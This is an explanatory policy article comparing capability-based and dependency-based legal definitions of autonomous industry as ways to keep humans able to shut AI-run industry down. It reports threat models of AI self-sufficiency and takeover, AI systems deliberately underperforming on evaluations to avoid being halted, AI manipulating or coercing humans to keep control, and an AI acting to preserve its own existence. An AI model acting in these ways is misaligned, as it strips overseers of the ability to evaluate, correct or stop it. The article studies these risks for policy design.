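# Capability-based and dependency-based legal definitions of autonomous industry

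## The two kinds of definition and why they are proposed

Autonomous industry is industry that AI systems run with little or no human labour, including robot factories and the data centres and power plants that the AI itself relies on. It does not yet exist in full. Lawmakers who want people to stay in control of it would have to define which machines and facilities they mean, and they could do so in two ways. A capability-based rule applies to a machine or facility because of capabilities such as strength, mobility or onboard computing power. For example, a legislature might ban robots that can lift more than a set weight. A dependency-based rule requires a machine or facility to keep needing a specified human input to go on working. Such a rule might allow the strongest robot on the market, provided that only human technicians can repair it.

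People propose both kinds of definition because they worry that humans may lose the ability to stop the machines. AI systems run on chips that people make and on electricity from plants that people operate, so at present people could stop them by refusing to do that work. Such a refusal is one form of shutdown leverage, which is people's practical power to stop a facility, by command or by withholding an input, with losses they are willing to accept. This form lasts only as long as the machines need people. Hiroshi Yamakawa, an AI researcher at the University of Tokyo, was early to discuss deliberately prolonging that need. In *The Path to Self-Sustaining AI* (2024), he wrote that humanity might delay the point at which AI can sustain itself in order to keep some bargaining power. He also warned that such a delay could harden the conflict between people and an AI system that aims to preserve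 its own existence, a risk that still applies to any dependency-based rule.

### Self-sufficient AI and how soon it might come

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, defined a self-sufficient AI population in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence. It is a set of AI systems, together with the chips, power supply, factories and robots behind them, that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. She offered the term as a replacement for "artificial general intelligence", which she finds too easy to water down. The definition is also directly relevant to the risk that AI systems might kill everyone, since systems that did so before they were self-sufficient would also cause their own end.

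To avoid powering down, the AI systems would have to direct robots to repair power plants and the buildings that house the chips. To grow, they would have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and put up new buildings and power sources. Over longer periods, they would need new science to get around shortages of materials and energy. Cotra wrote that AI clearly lacked these abilities at the time, but she thought a self-sufficient population was possible within five years and more likely than not within ten.

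Her forecast rests on the parallel automation of software work and physical work, along with large gains in general intelligence. It also rests on her expectation that once AI can handle every step of its own production, AI companies, chip factories and their equipment suppliers will race to hand the work over because doing so will be faster and cheaper. She doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would hold the AI industry back by more than a couple of years. A capability-based or dependency-based law would be such a regulatory barrier, so her forecast describes what happens where no strong law of either kind is in force.

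Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter *Understanding AI*, thinks Cotra's dates are far too early. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate in the magazine *Asterisk*, the two accept the same milestone but differ by decades on when it will arrive. Lee's median estimate is 50 years. He puts the chance of it happening within 20 years at less than 10%, and the chance that it never happens at 10 or 20%.

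Much of Lee's case comes from seeing robots spread more slowly than he expected. Six years before the debate he visited Starship, a company whose small wheeled robots deliver lunch along pavements, and wrote that such machines seemed about to be everywhere. The robots worked and the company has since grown a great deal, but they are still not everywhere. He suspects that reliability, repair labour and thin margins slowed them down. Humanoid robots face the same problems on a larger scale. A prototype might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on its battery and break after a few days, whereas a human body can work for decades. Lee also doubts that current robot hands come close to human ones, which have dense touch sensing and fine control of force. Even after someone builds a robot that can do everything a person can, he would allow another 10 to 20 years to produce the hundred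 million or more cheap, repairable units needed to replace people.

Cotra answers that manufacturers already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots, and that these robots are more likely limited by their AI than by their hardware. If so, better AI would quickly make existing robots useful. She also thinks that far more intelligent systems might skip humanoids and develop small self-replicating machines based on biological principles. Lee does not rule that out, but he thinks it could take decades.

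Lee and Cotra also disagree about knowledge that nobody has written down. Lee thinks that if every employee of the semiconductor industry vanished, leaving the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra replies that companies will have trained AI on that work because automating it is profitable, and that a general enough learner could start badly and improve by trial and error. Lee is less sure about the profit, because replacing a chip factory's staff saves their salaries but is hugely profitable only if the staff are what limits output. Cotra points to the demand for AI chips, which already strains the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC and gives companies a reason to build and staff many more factories.

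No measured trend settles their disagreement about dates. Cotra wants someone to map the whole chain of AI production and count the people in it, and can only guess that it needs tens of millions today. For the design of a law, the dates matter less than the period both Lee and Cotra expect, in which machines do nearly all of the work and people do the small remainder. Lee thinks firms will automate 95% to 99% of a job and hire a person for the rest, perhaps for a very long time. Cotra expects a period when nobody can say how replaceable the last few people are. A dependency-based rule would be meant to keep industry at this stage. It would typically fail when a facility kept people in nominal roles that satisfied the rule on paper but that it could do without.

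In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which they present as a rough research note for Forethought, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar describe three stages through which industry might stop needing people. In the first, AI directs human labourers, for instance through phones that film their work and give advice. Better workers, better-run firms and a shift of people into manual jobs might together raise physical output about tenfold. In the second, fully autonomous robot factories build more robot factories. The world's robot population last took six years to double, but Davidson and Hadshar estimate that self-replicating robots might at first double in about a year. They reason partly that American manufacturing each year produces goods worth about half of its own physical capital, and that AI management could speed this up. In the third stage, nanotechnology, very small machines might double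 in days or weeks, a figure based on the breeding rates of fruit flies and rats. People still do the physical work in the first stage and could refuse to do it. By the end of the second, industry would no longer depend on their work, unless they had chosen not to automate everything, which Davidson and Hadshar accept is possible.

### Why the two kinds of rule can come apart

A capability is a property of the machine. An inspector can measure how much a robot can lift on a test bench, and the result holds wherever the robot goes, until someone alters its hardware or software. A dependency is a relation between the machine and people, so it can disappear without any change to the machine, for example when the owner buys a repair robot or finds a second source of parts.

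Cotra's definition depends on the difference between what an AI could do and what it has been deployed to do. Planned Obsolescence explains that developers could build an AI that would be self-sufficient if it ran its whole supply chain, but not deploy it that widely. People might still build and maintain power plants by hand. If everyone died, the AI might struggle to produce the robots it needed before the grid failed, although Cotra accepts that it might find a way around this. So a capable AI is not self-sufficient until its owners have deployed it throughout the chain that produces and powers it. A law could target either the AI's abilities or its deployment.

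The philosopher Aydin Mohseni has put the two quantities into a formal model. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, has people and AI divide one unit of resources. Capability, written κ, is how much the AI produces towards its own goal from each unit. Independence, written θ, is the fraction of that productivity the AI keeps if people stop contributing; it runs from 0 (full dependence) to 1 (none). An AI that does not care about people will give them resources only to keep its own production up, so it will part with at most 1 − θ. People, for their part, need two things from the bargain. They need a share x̄ large enough to sustain their labour and institutions, and a share x_h large enough to leave them as well off as they were before AI. A bargain that leaves both sides better off therefore exists only if

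θ < 1 − max(x̄, x_h).

Capability, κ, does not appear in the condition because it multiplies what the AI gains from human help and what it produces without that help in the same way. In the formula Mohseni uses for computations, x_h equals 1/s, where s is the factor by which AI has multiplied the productivity of resources in human hands. If AI has doubled that productivity, people need half the resources to be as well off as before, and the bargain fails once the AI can keep half of its output without human help, however capable it is.

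This is the clearest theoretical reason to write law about dependency, and Mohseni concludes that governments should monitor how much of the labour, chips and power behind AI still requires people, "not only the capability of AI". The result has limits. Mohseni models independence as separate from capability, yet also assumes, without proving it, that independence rises as capability grows. If the two are closely linked, a cap on capability would also preserve AI's dependence on people. The model also includes a second source of leverage, the losses people can impose on the AI if bargaining fails, which does not require the AI to need them.

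Capability-based rules have a weakness when the capability is a skill. Mohseni shows that if people would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable, and if such an AI would lose less by hiding its capability than it expects to gain by continuing to operate, then every highly capable AI has a reason to hide it, including well-meaning ones. Evaluations then provide no information. The result assumes that highly capable systems are not too common. It applies much less to physical traits, because a robot that can lift 200 kilograms could underperform in a test, but an engineer can determine the strength of its motors by inspecting the parts. This suggests that capability-based rules will work better for hardware than for software.

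Dependence on people does not offer complete protection either, because people have leverage only if they are free to withhold what they provide. Cotra points out that AI systems that still rely on people for physical tasks might take over and keep control by manipulating or coercing those people.

### Three human inputs and an example factory

Dependency-based rules can require three kinds of human input. Maintenance is the repair and upkeep of machines. Supply covers the parts, materials, fuel or energy that people control. Authorization is a person's permission for a machine to start or continue running, which may be needed because running without it is illegal or because the machine is unable to run without it.

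An invented factory illustrates the differences. It has 1,000 robots, 20 human technicians, 90 days of spare parts and an operating licence that two people renew every 7 days. Without repair, one robot in five fails each year, so the technicians face about 200 breakdowns a year, or roughly four a week. The spare parts are a buffer, meaning stock or spare capacity that lets a facility keep running after people withdraw an input.

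An inspector applying a capability-based rule would examine what the 1,000 robots can lift, where they can go and what computers they carry, while one applying a dependency-based rule would look at the technicians, the storeroom and the licence. If the owner replaced the 20 technicians with repair machines bought from another firm, the robots would no longer depend on humans for maintenance. A capability-based rule that covered only the 1,000 production robots would still apply as before, because those robots would not have changed.

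A legislature that wanted to quantify dependency could use a measure from Cotra's later writing. In another 2026 post on Planned Obsolescence, she proposes measuring how much output a sector would lose if it lost all its people. For every major sector in history, she writes, the answer has been 100%. In her terms, a sector reaches adequacy when the loss first drops below 100%, so that machines can keep up some production without people. It reaches parity when losing the AI would slow it more than losing the people would, and supremacy when output would rise without people. Her loss figure is essentially Mohseni's 1 − θ, so her measure is compatible with the bargaining model.

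The example factory shows that such a yardstick would have to specify which input is withdrawn and for how long. If output is proportional to the number of working robots, the factory loses about 0.4% of its output a week after the technicians leave, and 20% after a year. If the two licence-holders refuse to renew, and the robots cannot run without the licence, it loses all its output within 7 days. A statute that required only "dependence on people" would cover both cases, though they give people very different amounts of power. Dependence would also be hard to measure. Cotra expects that nobody will notice when a sector first reaches adequacy, because nobody will take the people away to find out. A regulator might have to order trial withdrawals.

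### What existing law defines

As of December 2026, no known statute defines autonomous industry in either way for the purpose of keeping people able to stop it. The nearest is Montana Code Annotated's *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025), which covers critical infrastructure that an AI system controls in whole or in part and requires the deployer to develop a reasonable risk management policy. It does not require human input or limit capability. The bill as the Montana Legislature first considered it would have made deployers ensure that they could disable the AI's control and return the facility to human control "within a reasonable amount of time". Legislators removed that duty before passage, according to MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom*. Even the original clause would have secured only the power to command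 the infrastructure, which could still have run for years without human input.

A federal rule on robots, in force since July 28, 2026, has a different purpose. FCC (2026), a notice from the Federal Communications Commission, put foreign-produced "advanced robotic devices" on a list of equipment that cannot receive new authorizations, on the ground that foreign actors could use them to spy, take them over remotely or disrupt supply. *FCC Adds Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List*, a summary by the law firm Steptoe, says the category includes autonomous mobile robots, humanoids and quadrupeds. This is close to a capability-based definition, and a later law could reuse it, but whether the ban covers a robot depends on where it was made.

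Proposals in Congress concern AI models more than the industry those models might run. On September 3, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence, as Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported. Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines superintelligence entirely by capability, as a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so, or one that can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The ban would cover such a system even if it depended on people for all its electricity. Representative Ro Khanna's planned Human Control Over AI Act relies more on authorization. A new federal agency would license the training and deployment of models and set standards for kill switches, according to Stan's *'Civilizational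 extinction risk'* (2026), which is based on a summary of the bill. For workplace robots, the closest approach so far is local. In September 2026, the supervisors of San Mateo County, California, voted 4-0 for a permit system for businesses that use AI-controlled robots, as TechSpot's *California county wants businesses replacing workers with robots to offer equal-pay jobs* (2026) reported.

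## Limits on what robots and facilities can do

To write a capability-based rule, a legislature has to choose a property that an inspector can measure, such as lifting strength, and set a threshold above which the rule applies. It also has to decide whether one such property is enough or a machine must have several, and whether the rule applies everywhere, only near people or dangerous sites, or only to certain owners.

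Suppose each of the 1,000 robots in the example factory can lift 40 kilograms. A ban on robots that can lift more than 50 kilograms would not affect the factory, but lowering the limit to 30 kilograms would close it. A ban based on strength alone would also cover automated cranes and the fixed arms that weld car bodies, which few people want to outlaw. The legislature could exempt these machines by limiting the ban to robots that can both lift more than 30 kilograms and move around a building by themselves. But the factory's owner could then escape the ban by either reducing how much the robots can lift or removing their ability to move around by themselves.

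### RAND's proposals for robots

*Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025), published by the research organisation RAND, makes detailed proposals for limits of this kind, mainly to address the risk of hijacking. Millions of robots, drones and driverless vehicles are already in use, and a hostile state, a criminal group or a misaligned AI that took control of many at once could use them as a physical force. In one scenario, hijacked machines carry explosives to the hundreds of oil and gas tanks around the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach, while driverless vehicles block the highways and locomotives block the railways. The attack would directly endanger about a million people and disrupt a third of American container shipping capacity. If robots had taken over repair work, people trained to do it could be scarce, and repairs might be slow.

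Vermeer and colleagues worry most about robots that combine high mobility, dexterous manipulation and enough onboard computing power to run artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can do any intellectual task a human can. A robot with all three could do many kinds of useful work, but a hijacker could use it for just as many kinds of harm. They suggest that governments might ban such robots in some sensitive places and regulate them carefully elsewhere.

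The same combination of properties also matters for shutdown leverage, although RAND's concern is hijacking. Robots that can walk to a broken machine, open it, work out the fault and replace the part could take over from the example factory's 20 technicians. A rule against hijacking might therefore help preserve the need for human maintenance, at least while only robots with all three properties can do repairs.

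Some of RAND's suggested limits are much more modest. For certain uses, a regulator could cap a robot's speed, range of motion and torque (the turning force of its joints). Engineers can measure all three on a test bench. A slower gardening robot does less damage when it runs into someone, and a care robot with a limited grip is less likely to pinch the person it lifts. These caps protect people near the robot, but a robot that meets them could still keep a factory running without human help.

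Vermeer and colleagues also want designers to leave out whatever a robot does not need, so that a hijacked or faulty system can do less harm. They take this idea from cybersecurity, where it is called the principle of least functionality. A designer would include only the motors, joints, sensors and processors that the task requires, and would leave off the hands if the robot has nothing to handle. Anyone who wanted to add a capability would have to justify it to the regulator.

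An owner can use any robot below a threshold without explanation, but under least functionality, the owner of the example factory might have to explain why robots that move 15-kilogram parts need motors that can lift 40 kilograms. That would catch designs that sit just below a limit for no good reason. It would also give the regulator far more work, since judging the answers would require standards for each kind of job. Vermeer and colleagues expect that regulators would have to create such standards and build their own capacity for testing, especially for foreign robots.

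Vermeer and colleagues would make most restrictions depend on context. A robot that only vacuums floors should usually be free to work in homes and offices. It might need extra rules on a military base, and it should not enter a military command centre or the Oval Office, because the labour it saves there is worth far less than the secrets it could expose. They favour a ban across all civilian life only for the most dangerous combinations, such as an armed, generally capable robot controlled by AGI.

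One of their suggestions is that governments could ban completely autonomous operations that manufacture, assemble and deliver hazardous materials, if the economic or social benefits do not justify the extreme risks. Because such a ban would apply to the whole process, it could cover a plant in which every individual robot was weak and slow. However, if one person anywhere in the chain were enough to make a plant no longer "completely" autonomous, the owner could avoid the ban by hiring someone to press a button at the loading dock, and people would have no more power to stop the plant than before. A ban on full autonomy therefore has to specify which human contribution counts, as a dependency-based rule does.

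### Inspection and designs that only just comply

Vermeer and colleagues have doubts about their own proposals. For a ban to succeed, governments, manufacturers and users would have to agree that it was necessary, and in most settings they may conclude that the robots are worth the risk. A malicious builder could ignore the ban, and even a law-abiding one could design a robot that met its strict wording but defeated its purpose. Inspectors might also be unable to keep up, because there are likely to be very many robots. Vermeer and colleagues note that bans on autonomous weapons have run into similar difficulties.

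Suppose that the owner of the example factory has secretly upgraded 10 of its 1,000 robots beyond the legal threshold. An inspector who tests 50 robots at random has about a 60% chance of missing all ten, and would have to test about 260 for a 95% chance of finding at least one. Even a few upgraded robots might replace all the technicians if they can do repairs, because the factory has only about four breakdowns a week. Inspectors could do better by testing suspicious robots, such as those that spend their time near broken ones, but they would then need records of what each robot does as well as a test bench.

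### How chip makers responded to thresholds

American export limits on AI chips offer a way to test the worry about designs that only just comply. The comparison is imperfect because the limits are meant to deny computing power to rival countries, above all China, not to keep factories under human control. But they also depend on measured thresholds, and well-funded companies have had four years to respond to them. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security first issued the limits in October 2022 and redefined them a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023).

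The 2022 limits covered a chip only if it reached two thresholds. The first was a computing performance of 4,800 on a scale now called total processing performance, or TPP. A chip's TPP is the number of operations it can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. The second was an interconnect rate of 600 gigabytes a second, which is how fast the chip exchanges data with other chips. This rate matters because companies train large AI models on thousands of chips working together.

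Nvidia's A100 had a TPP of 4,992 and an interconnect of 600 gigabytes a second, so Nvidia could no longer sell it to China without a licence. The company brought out the A800, which computed just as fast but had an interconnect of 400 gigabytes a second. It then modified its newer flagship, the H100, in the same way to make the H800. The H800 had more than three times the threshold TPP, but Nvidia could sell it freely because its interconnect was below the threshold. Companies can avoid any rule that requires a combination of features by falling short on one of them, and the same would be true of RAND's combination of mobility, manipulation and onboard computing.

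The 2023 redefinition removed the interconnect test, so any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more needed a licence, however slowly it communicated with other chips. This ended sales of the A800 and H800. The Bureau also added a measure called performance density, a chip's TPP divided by the area of its silicon, to stop buyers from getting round the limit by combining many small, efficient chips. Nvidia responded with the H20, whose TPP of 2,368 was just below the 2,400 threshold for chips of its density. In April 2025 the US government required a licence for the H20 anyway, and it began granting them a few months later.

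Until January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security presumed that it would refuse licences to send such advanced chips to China. Under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), it now considers applications case by case if a chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The chip must be below both figures, so a manufacturer cannot adapt a chip to the rule by cutting only one of them, as Nvidia did in 2022. According to Introl's *BIS Reverses Course*, a post by a company that installs AI hardware, Nvidia's H200 has a TPP of 15,832 and AMD's MI325X has one of 20,800, within 1% of the limit. Both chips were already on sale and the Bureau named both as examples, so the government seems to have set the threshold to fit existing products.

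The Bureau wants to keep China's computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States, so it could justify a higher threshold as American chips improved. That reasoning would not apply to a limit meant to preserve human control, because robots that can do without human repairers can still do so after better models go on sale. Even so, manufacturers would press for similar increases, and the chip limits suggest that they might get them.

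The January policy also has provisions that a robot law could copy. Before each shipment, an American laboratory with no financial stake in the deal must confirm the chips' performance, and it may test a sample from each batch. Sampling works for new chips because chips of the same model are nearly identical. It would work for new robots for the same reason, but not for robots that owners have had years to modify individually. Another provision caps an exporter's shipments of a product to China and Macau at 50% of what it has shipped to customers for use in the United States. Under a limit on each chip's performance, a buyer can still accumulate computing power by buying more chips, but a cap on the number of chips can slow this down.

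### From single chips to totals

Even a perfect limit on chip shipments would leave a large gap, because a company can rent computing power over the internet without importing anything. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced a rule to stop companies from using foreign data centres to get around the restrictions. The rule took effect on November 19, 2026, and is based on how much computing power a customer gets instead of how powerful each chip is.

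An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre that provides a total TPP of more than 12,000,000 to companies headquartered in Macau, China or other countries under an American arms embargo, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster. About 758 H200 chips would reach that total. The Bureau adds up the computing power of data centres that share work over a network and function as a unified whole, so an operator cannot stay below the limit just by spreading its chips over several buildings. The rule also applies if a data centre starts serving such customers after the chips have arrived. Morrison Foerster advises companies with several sites to consider separating the computing they provide to these customers from the rest. Like the old thresholds, the new one gives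 companies a reason to redesign what they sell.

The government has also changed where the limits apply. A rule based only on a chip's destination would let a Chinese company buy through a subsidiary in another country, so since November 2023 the licence requirement has also depended on where the buyer is headquartered. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed this in May. A robot law that applied only in some places or to some owners would need a similar provision to cover leased robots and subsidiaries.

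Factors other than legal limits also affected trade. In November, Betz reported in *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (2026) that Nvidia had stopped sending China licensed chips from the Hopper generation, which includes the H200, after selling $2.4 billion worth in the latest quarter. Later that week, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that no further restrictions on older Nvidia chips were needed (ABC News, *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports*, 2026).

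The chip limits support RAND's concern about designs that meet the letter of a ban. The limits still had an effect, since Nvidia had to weaken its products each time and the H20 had less than a sixth of the H100's computing performance. But they also show that a threshold needs frequent revision. The Bureau can revise its rules without first asking for public comment. If Congress wrote a lifting limit for robots into a statute, it would have to pass a new law whenever manufacturers found a way around the limit, so it would probably do better to let an agency set the figures.

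### Thresholds set too high

A threshold can also be so high that no existing machine meets it. The UK Ministry of Defence once defined an autonomous weapon as one "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". The ministry contrasted this with an automated system, which follows programmed rules, according to the trade publication Army Technology. On a strict reading, a weapon that found and attacked targets without human help would count as automated unless it also understood what its commanders wanted to achieve.

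In 2018 a House of Lords committee on AI criticised this approach. *Lords AI committee*, by the weapons-control campaign group Article 36, reports that the committee found Britain's definitions "clearly out of step" with those of other countries and wanted the government to bring them into line within eight months. Article 36 described the British definition as science fiction. A government could support a ban on autonomous weapons under that definition without giving up any weapon it had or was likely to get soon.

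The American definition requires much less of the machine. The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can choose and attack targets without further input from an operator. A weapon counts as autonomous even if an operator supervises it and can override it, as DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) notes. Human Rights Watch (2023) points out that the Pentagon has dropped the word "human" from the 2012 version's "human operator", but the directive still defines an operator as a person, so the change makes little difference.

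An observer can apply the American test by establishing whether a person has to choose the target after someone has switched the weapon on, without judging what the machine understands. That makes it a better model for a law on industry, but it has its own difficulties. The Pentagon calls a weapon semi-autonomous if it attacks only targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* finds it unclear how the department interprets that phrase. The broader the group, the less the operator decides. Similarly, a factory manager who approved a year's production at once could claim to have made every decision in it.

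Both definitions can be adapted to the example factory. If the law covered factories whose AI understands the owner's higher-level intent, the owner could reply that the control system only follows a production schedule, and an inspector would struggle to prove otherwise. If the law instead covered factories that can produce goods without further human intervention once someone has started them, the legislature would have to specify for how long. A one-hour test would cover many ordinary automated plants, while a one-month test would exclude the example factory, because its licence expires after 7 days unless two people renew it. The American wording describes a capability to work without human input, so any law that borrows it will have to deal with dependency too.

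In the debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *AI in the UK (Liaison Committee Report) Debate* (2022), the House of Lords heard that the mismatch between British and allied definitions would hold back the work of a new defence centre for AI. The government agreed that its definitions should not diverge from those of its allies, but instead of simply switching to the American wording, it called the subject challenging and responded with a long comparison of definitions. By 2023 another Lords committee was complaining that the country had no operational definition. The UK Government's *Government response to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee* reproduces the committee's view that this made it hard to form meaningful policy or take a full part in international talks.

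The committee proposed its own definitions. Airforce Technology reported that a "fully" autonomous weapon would be one that, once activated, can identify, select and attack targets with lethal force without further intervention by an operator, which is close to the American wording. A second category would cover partial autonomy, since a weapon may be autonomous in some functions and not in others. The government remained reluctant to adopt a working definition, according to Computer Weekly's *Lords split over UK government approach to autonomous weapons*. In April 2024 Lord Browne told the House that the government was understood to use NATO's definition of "autonomous", which relies on vague terms such as "desired", "goals" and "unpredictable" (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence in Weapon Systems Committee Report Debate*, 2024). He argued that even a provisional definition would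 be useful, because without one Parliament had to guess what the government thought.

RAND's proposals carry a similar risk. Vermeer and colleagues suggest banning AGI from the software that controls mobile robots and allowing only narrow AI, specialised for navigation and the task at hand. Under their definition of AGI, the ban would not cover an AI that could run every process in the example factory but could not match people at some unrelated intellectual task. A legislature worried about autonomous industry would do better to list the tasks that matter, such as diagnosing a fault, replacing a motor or ordering parts.

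### Fleets of limited robots

Most capability limits apply to one machine at a time, although the danger may come from many machines working together. *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that officials applying the American weapons definition in Directive 3000.09 look for autonomy in the individual drone or missile. But software that directs many drones can also choose targets and decide when to strike, and it may soon do so without a person. Ukraine already coordinates about 400 types of drone through a shared software system, Delta, though people still operate the drones. CSIS wants the definition to cover the software that commands weapons as well as the weapons themselves. In June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that.

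A fleet can exceed a limit that each of its robots meets. In the example factory, each of the 1,000 robots can lift 40 kilograms, so all of them comply if the law bans robots that can lift more than 50. Five of them working together can lift 200 kilograms, provided that the load has enough places to grip and their software coordinates them well. A team of five may be less convenient for the owner than one strong robot, but it can do much the same job.

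Strength adds up across machines in this way, but speed and fine dexterity do not. Ten slow robots cannot overtake one fast one, and no number of robots with thick fingers can reach into a narrow gap. A legislature could therefore safely limit speed or fine dexterity robot by robot. For strength, it would also need to limit the total or how well the robots can coordinate. The 2022 chip rule limited interconnect speed, because chips with slow interconnects are less useful in large groups. A comparable robot law might restrict how quickly robots can exchange commands, though ordinary warehouse fleets rely on such exchanges to avoid collisions.

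A limit on totals would require the law to define what counts as one facility. Together, the factory's robots can lift 40 tonnes. If the law allowed 20 tonnes per facility, the owner could stay within the limit by moving 500 robots into a second company next door. The November chip rule suggests a solution, which is to count linked sites as one if they share resources and function as a whole. An inspector would then have to examine networks, contracts and ownership, so the rule would lose some of the simplicity that makes a physical threshold attractive.

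Computing power adds up most easily, and it does not have to be inside the robot. If the law limited each robot's onboard computer to a TPP of 500, too little to run a large AI model, the 1,000 robots would still have 500,000 between them. The owner could install the same amount in a side room with 32 H200 chips and use it to direct the robots by radio. Vermeer and colleagues at RAND would limit onboard computing because a robot that cannot run a large model is less useful to a hijacker. This holds only if the robot cannot get instructions from a large model elsewhere, which is partly why they would also restrict wireless connections. Chip exporters faced a similar problem when customers began to rent computing power that they could not import. A sensible limit on a factory's computing would cover the servers that direct the robots as well as the robots.

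### New software on old hardware

Software can also make a robot more capable after it has passed inspection. In *Embodied AI*, Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025) expect robots to advance rapidly through better software, with fewer human bottlenecks. They say new AI models for robots have arrived faster than hardware that can make full use of them. Where the hardware is already good enough, a new model could add skills at once. Such jumps are more likely if Cotra is right that AI limits today's humanoid robots more than their bodies do, but they would be smaller if Lee's doubts about robot hands are correct.

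Perlo and colleagues also find that current robot regulations are poorly suited to systems that are highly autonomous and keep learning. A safety test covers the robot only as it is on the day of the test, so if its behaviour changes as it learns, the certificate may soon be out of date. They warn against adding new rules without considering existing ones, because the European Union's AI Act and its machinery rules already overlap in confusing ways.

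After an update, the robots in the example factory might be able to repair one another. The factory would then no longer need its 20 technicians, but the robots would still lift 40 kilograms and move at the same speed, so repeating the physical tests would give the same results. To catch the change, the law would have to require tests of skills as well, such as whether a robot can replace a broken motor without help. A capable AI could perform badly on such a test on purpose, as Mohseni described, and the owner might also have a reason to make the robots fail.

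Another approach is to choose hardware limits that no software can overcome. An arm bolted to the floor cannot repair a machine beyond its reach, and a gripper made to hold one kind of box may be unable to undo a small connector. Least functionality helps because it removes spare physical ability that a later software update could exploit. The regulator would have to judge a robot by the most its hardware could do with the best software it might ever run, which is harder to establish than what the robot does today. The regulator would also have to keep checking for new tools and attachments, since a better gripper could add an ability that the original design left out.

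## Requiring that people do the maintenance

A limit on lifting strength would not cover a software update that enabled the robots in the example factory to repair one another. A legislature could address that risk directly by requiring that people do the repairs, however capable the robots become. Because machines wear out, the factory would still need its technicians, and if they refused to work, the robots would fail one by one.

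No known law reserves robot repair for people for this purpose. The evidence comes from aircraft, chipmaking machines and tractors, whose maintenance governments or manufacturers have restricted for other reasons. Any conclusions about robot factories are inferences from those fields.

### How the rule would work

The simplest version would reserve certain repairs for licensed people. Aviation law has a similar requirement in the United States and Europe, where a certified person or organisation must approve an aircraft's return to service after maintenance. In the example factory, the law might let only licensed people replace motors, joints and control boards, and leave cleaning and charging to the robots. Designers could undermine such a list by building an arm that clips on and off, since the owner could then argue that changing it was ordinary operation and not repair.

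Technicians could also falsely sign for repairs that robots had done. With only about four breakdowns a week, one technician could sign for every repair. An inspector could compare the repair records with the technicians' working hours, or ask the technicians to fix a broken robot without help. The repair test would also show whether technicians who rarely did repairs still knew how.

A stricter law could allow only licensed people to hold certain parts or diagnostic tools. A robot with the skill to replace a motor would then have no replacement to install. Manufacturers already impose similar restrictions for commercial reasons. *四大优先事项加强航空供应链* (2026), a press release from the International Air Transport Association, which represents airlines, criticises long-term limits on repair instructions, tools, approved repair networks and the distribution of spare parts. A robot law could restrict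 the same four things. Owners would try to get round the law by copying parts, stripping them from other robots or buying them through middlemen.

The most direct version would ban robots from servicing robots. The legislature would have to decide whether a robot could still carry a spare motor to a technician or hold a panel open. If the example factory made robots, its owner could get around the ban by replacing the 200 that broke each year instead of repairing them. The law could close this gap by requiring a person to install every new robot.

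### How fast the example factory would run down

Unlike remote disabling, which can stop a machine at once, a refusal to repair takes effect only as fast as machines break. If one robot in five fails each year, independently of the others, and the survivors stay as reliable as before, the fraction still working t years after the technicians leave is

0.8^t.

This leaves 800 robots after one year, 640 after two and 512 after three. Half remain when 0.8^t = 0.5, so t = ln 0.5 / ln 0.8, or about 3.1 years. After ten years, about 107 robots would still work.

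Output could stay steady for a while as robots fail. If the factory needed only 700 robots to meet its orders, the owner would lose no sales for the first 1.6 years. But older machines tend to break more often, especially if nobody lubricates or adjusts them, so the number of working robots might fall faster as time passes.

The factory could also stop much sooner if its robots all rely on the same equipment, such as a charging system or the servers that direct them. Suppose there are five such pieces of equipment, none with a backup, and each has a one-in-five chance of failing within a year. The chance that all five still work after a year is 0.8^5, or about 33%. The chance that at least one has failed, stopping all 1,000 robots, reaches 50% after about seven and a half months. A legislature that wanted people to be able to stop the factory quickly by refusing to maintain it would therefore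 do better to reserve for them the repair of shared equipment than the repair of individual robots. The owner could respond by installing duplicates, which a regulator would find hard to forbid because they also protect against accidents.

The factory's 90 days of spare parts are enough for about 49 repairs. If the robots can install the parts, the factory runs at full strength for 90 days before the decline begins, and half the robots still work after about 3.4 years. If only the technicians can install them, the parts go unused and the decline begins on the day the technicians leave.

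Robots that could fit parts could also take parts from broken robots. If each broken robot supplied the part needed to repair one other, the factory would lose robots half as fast, and half of the robots would still work after about 6.2 years. This would not help if the same part failed in every robot, because no broken robot would have a working copy of that part.

### Russian airlines since 2022

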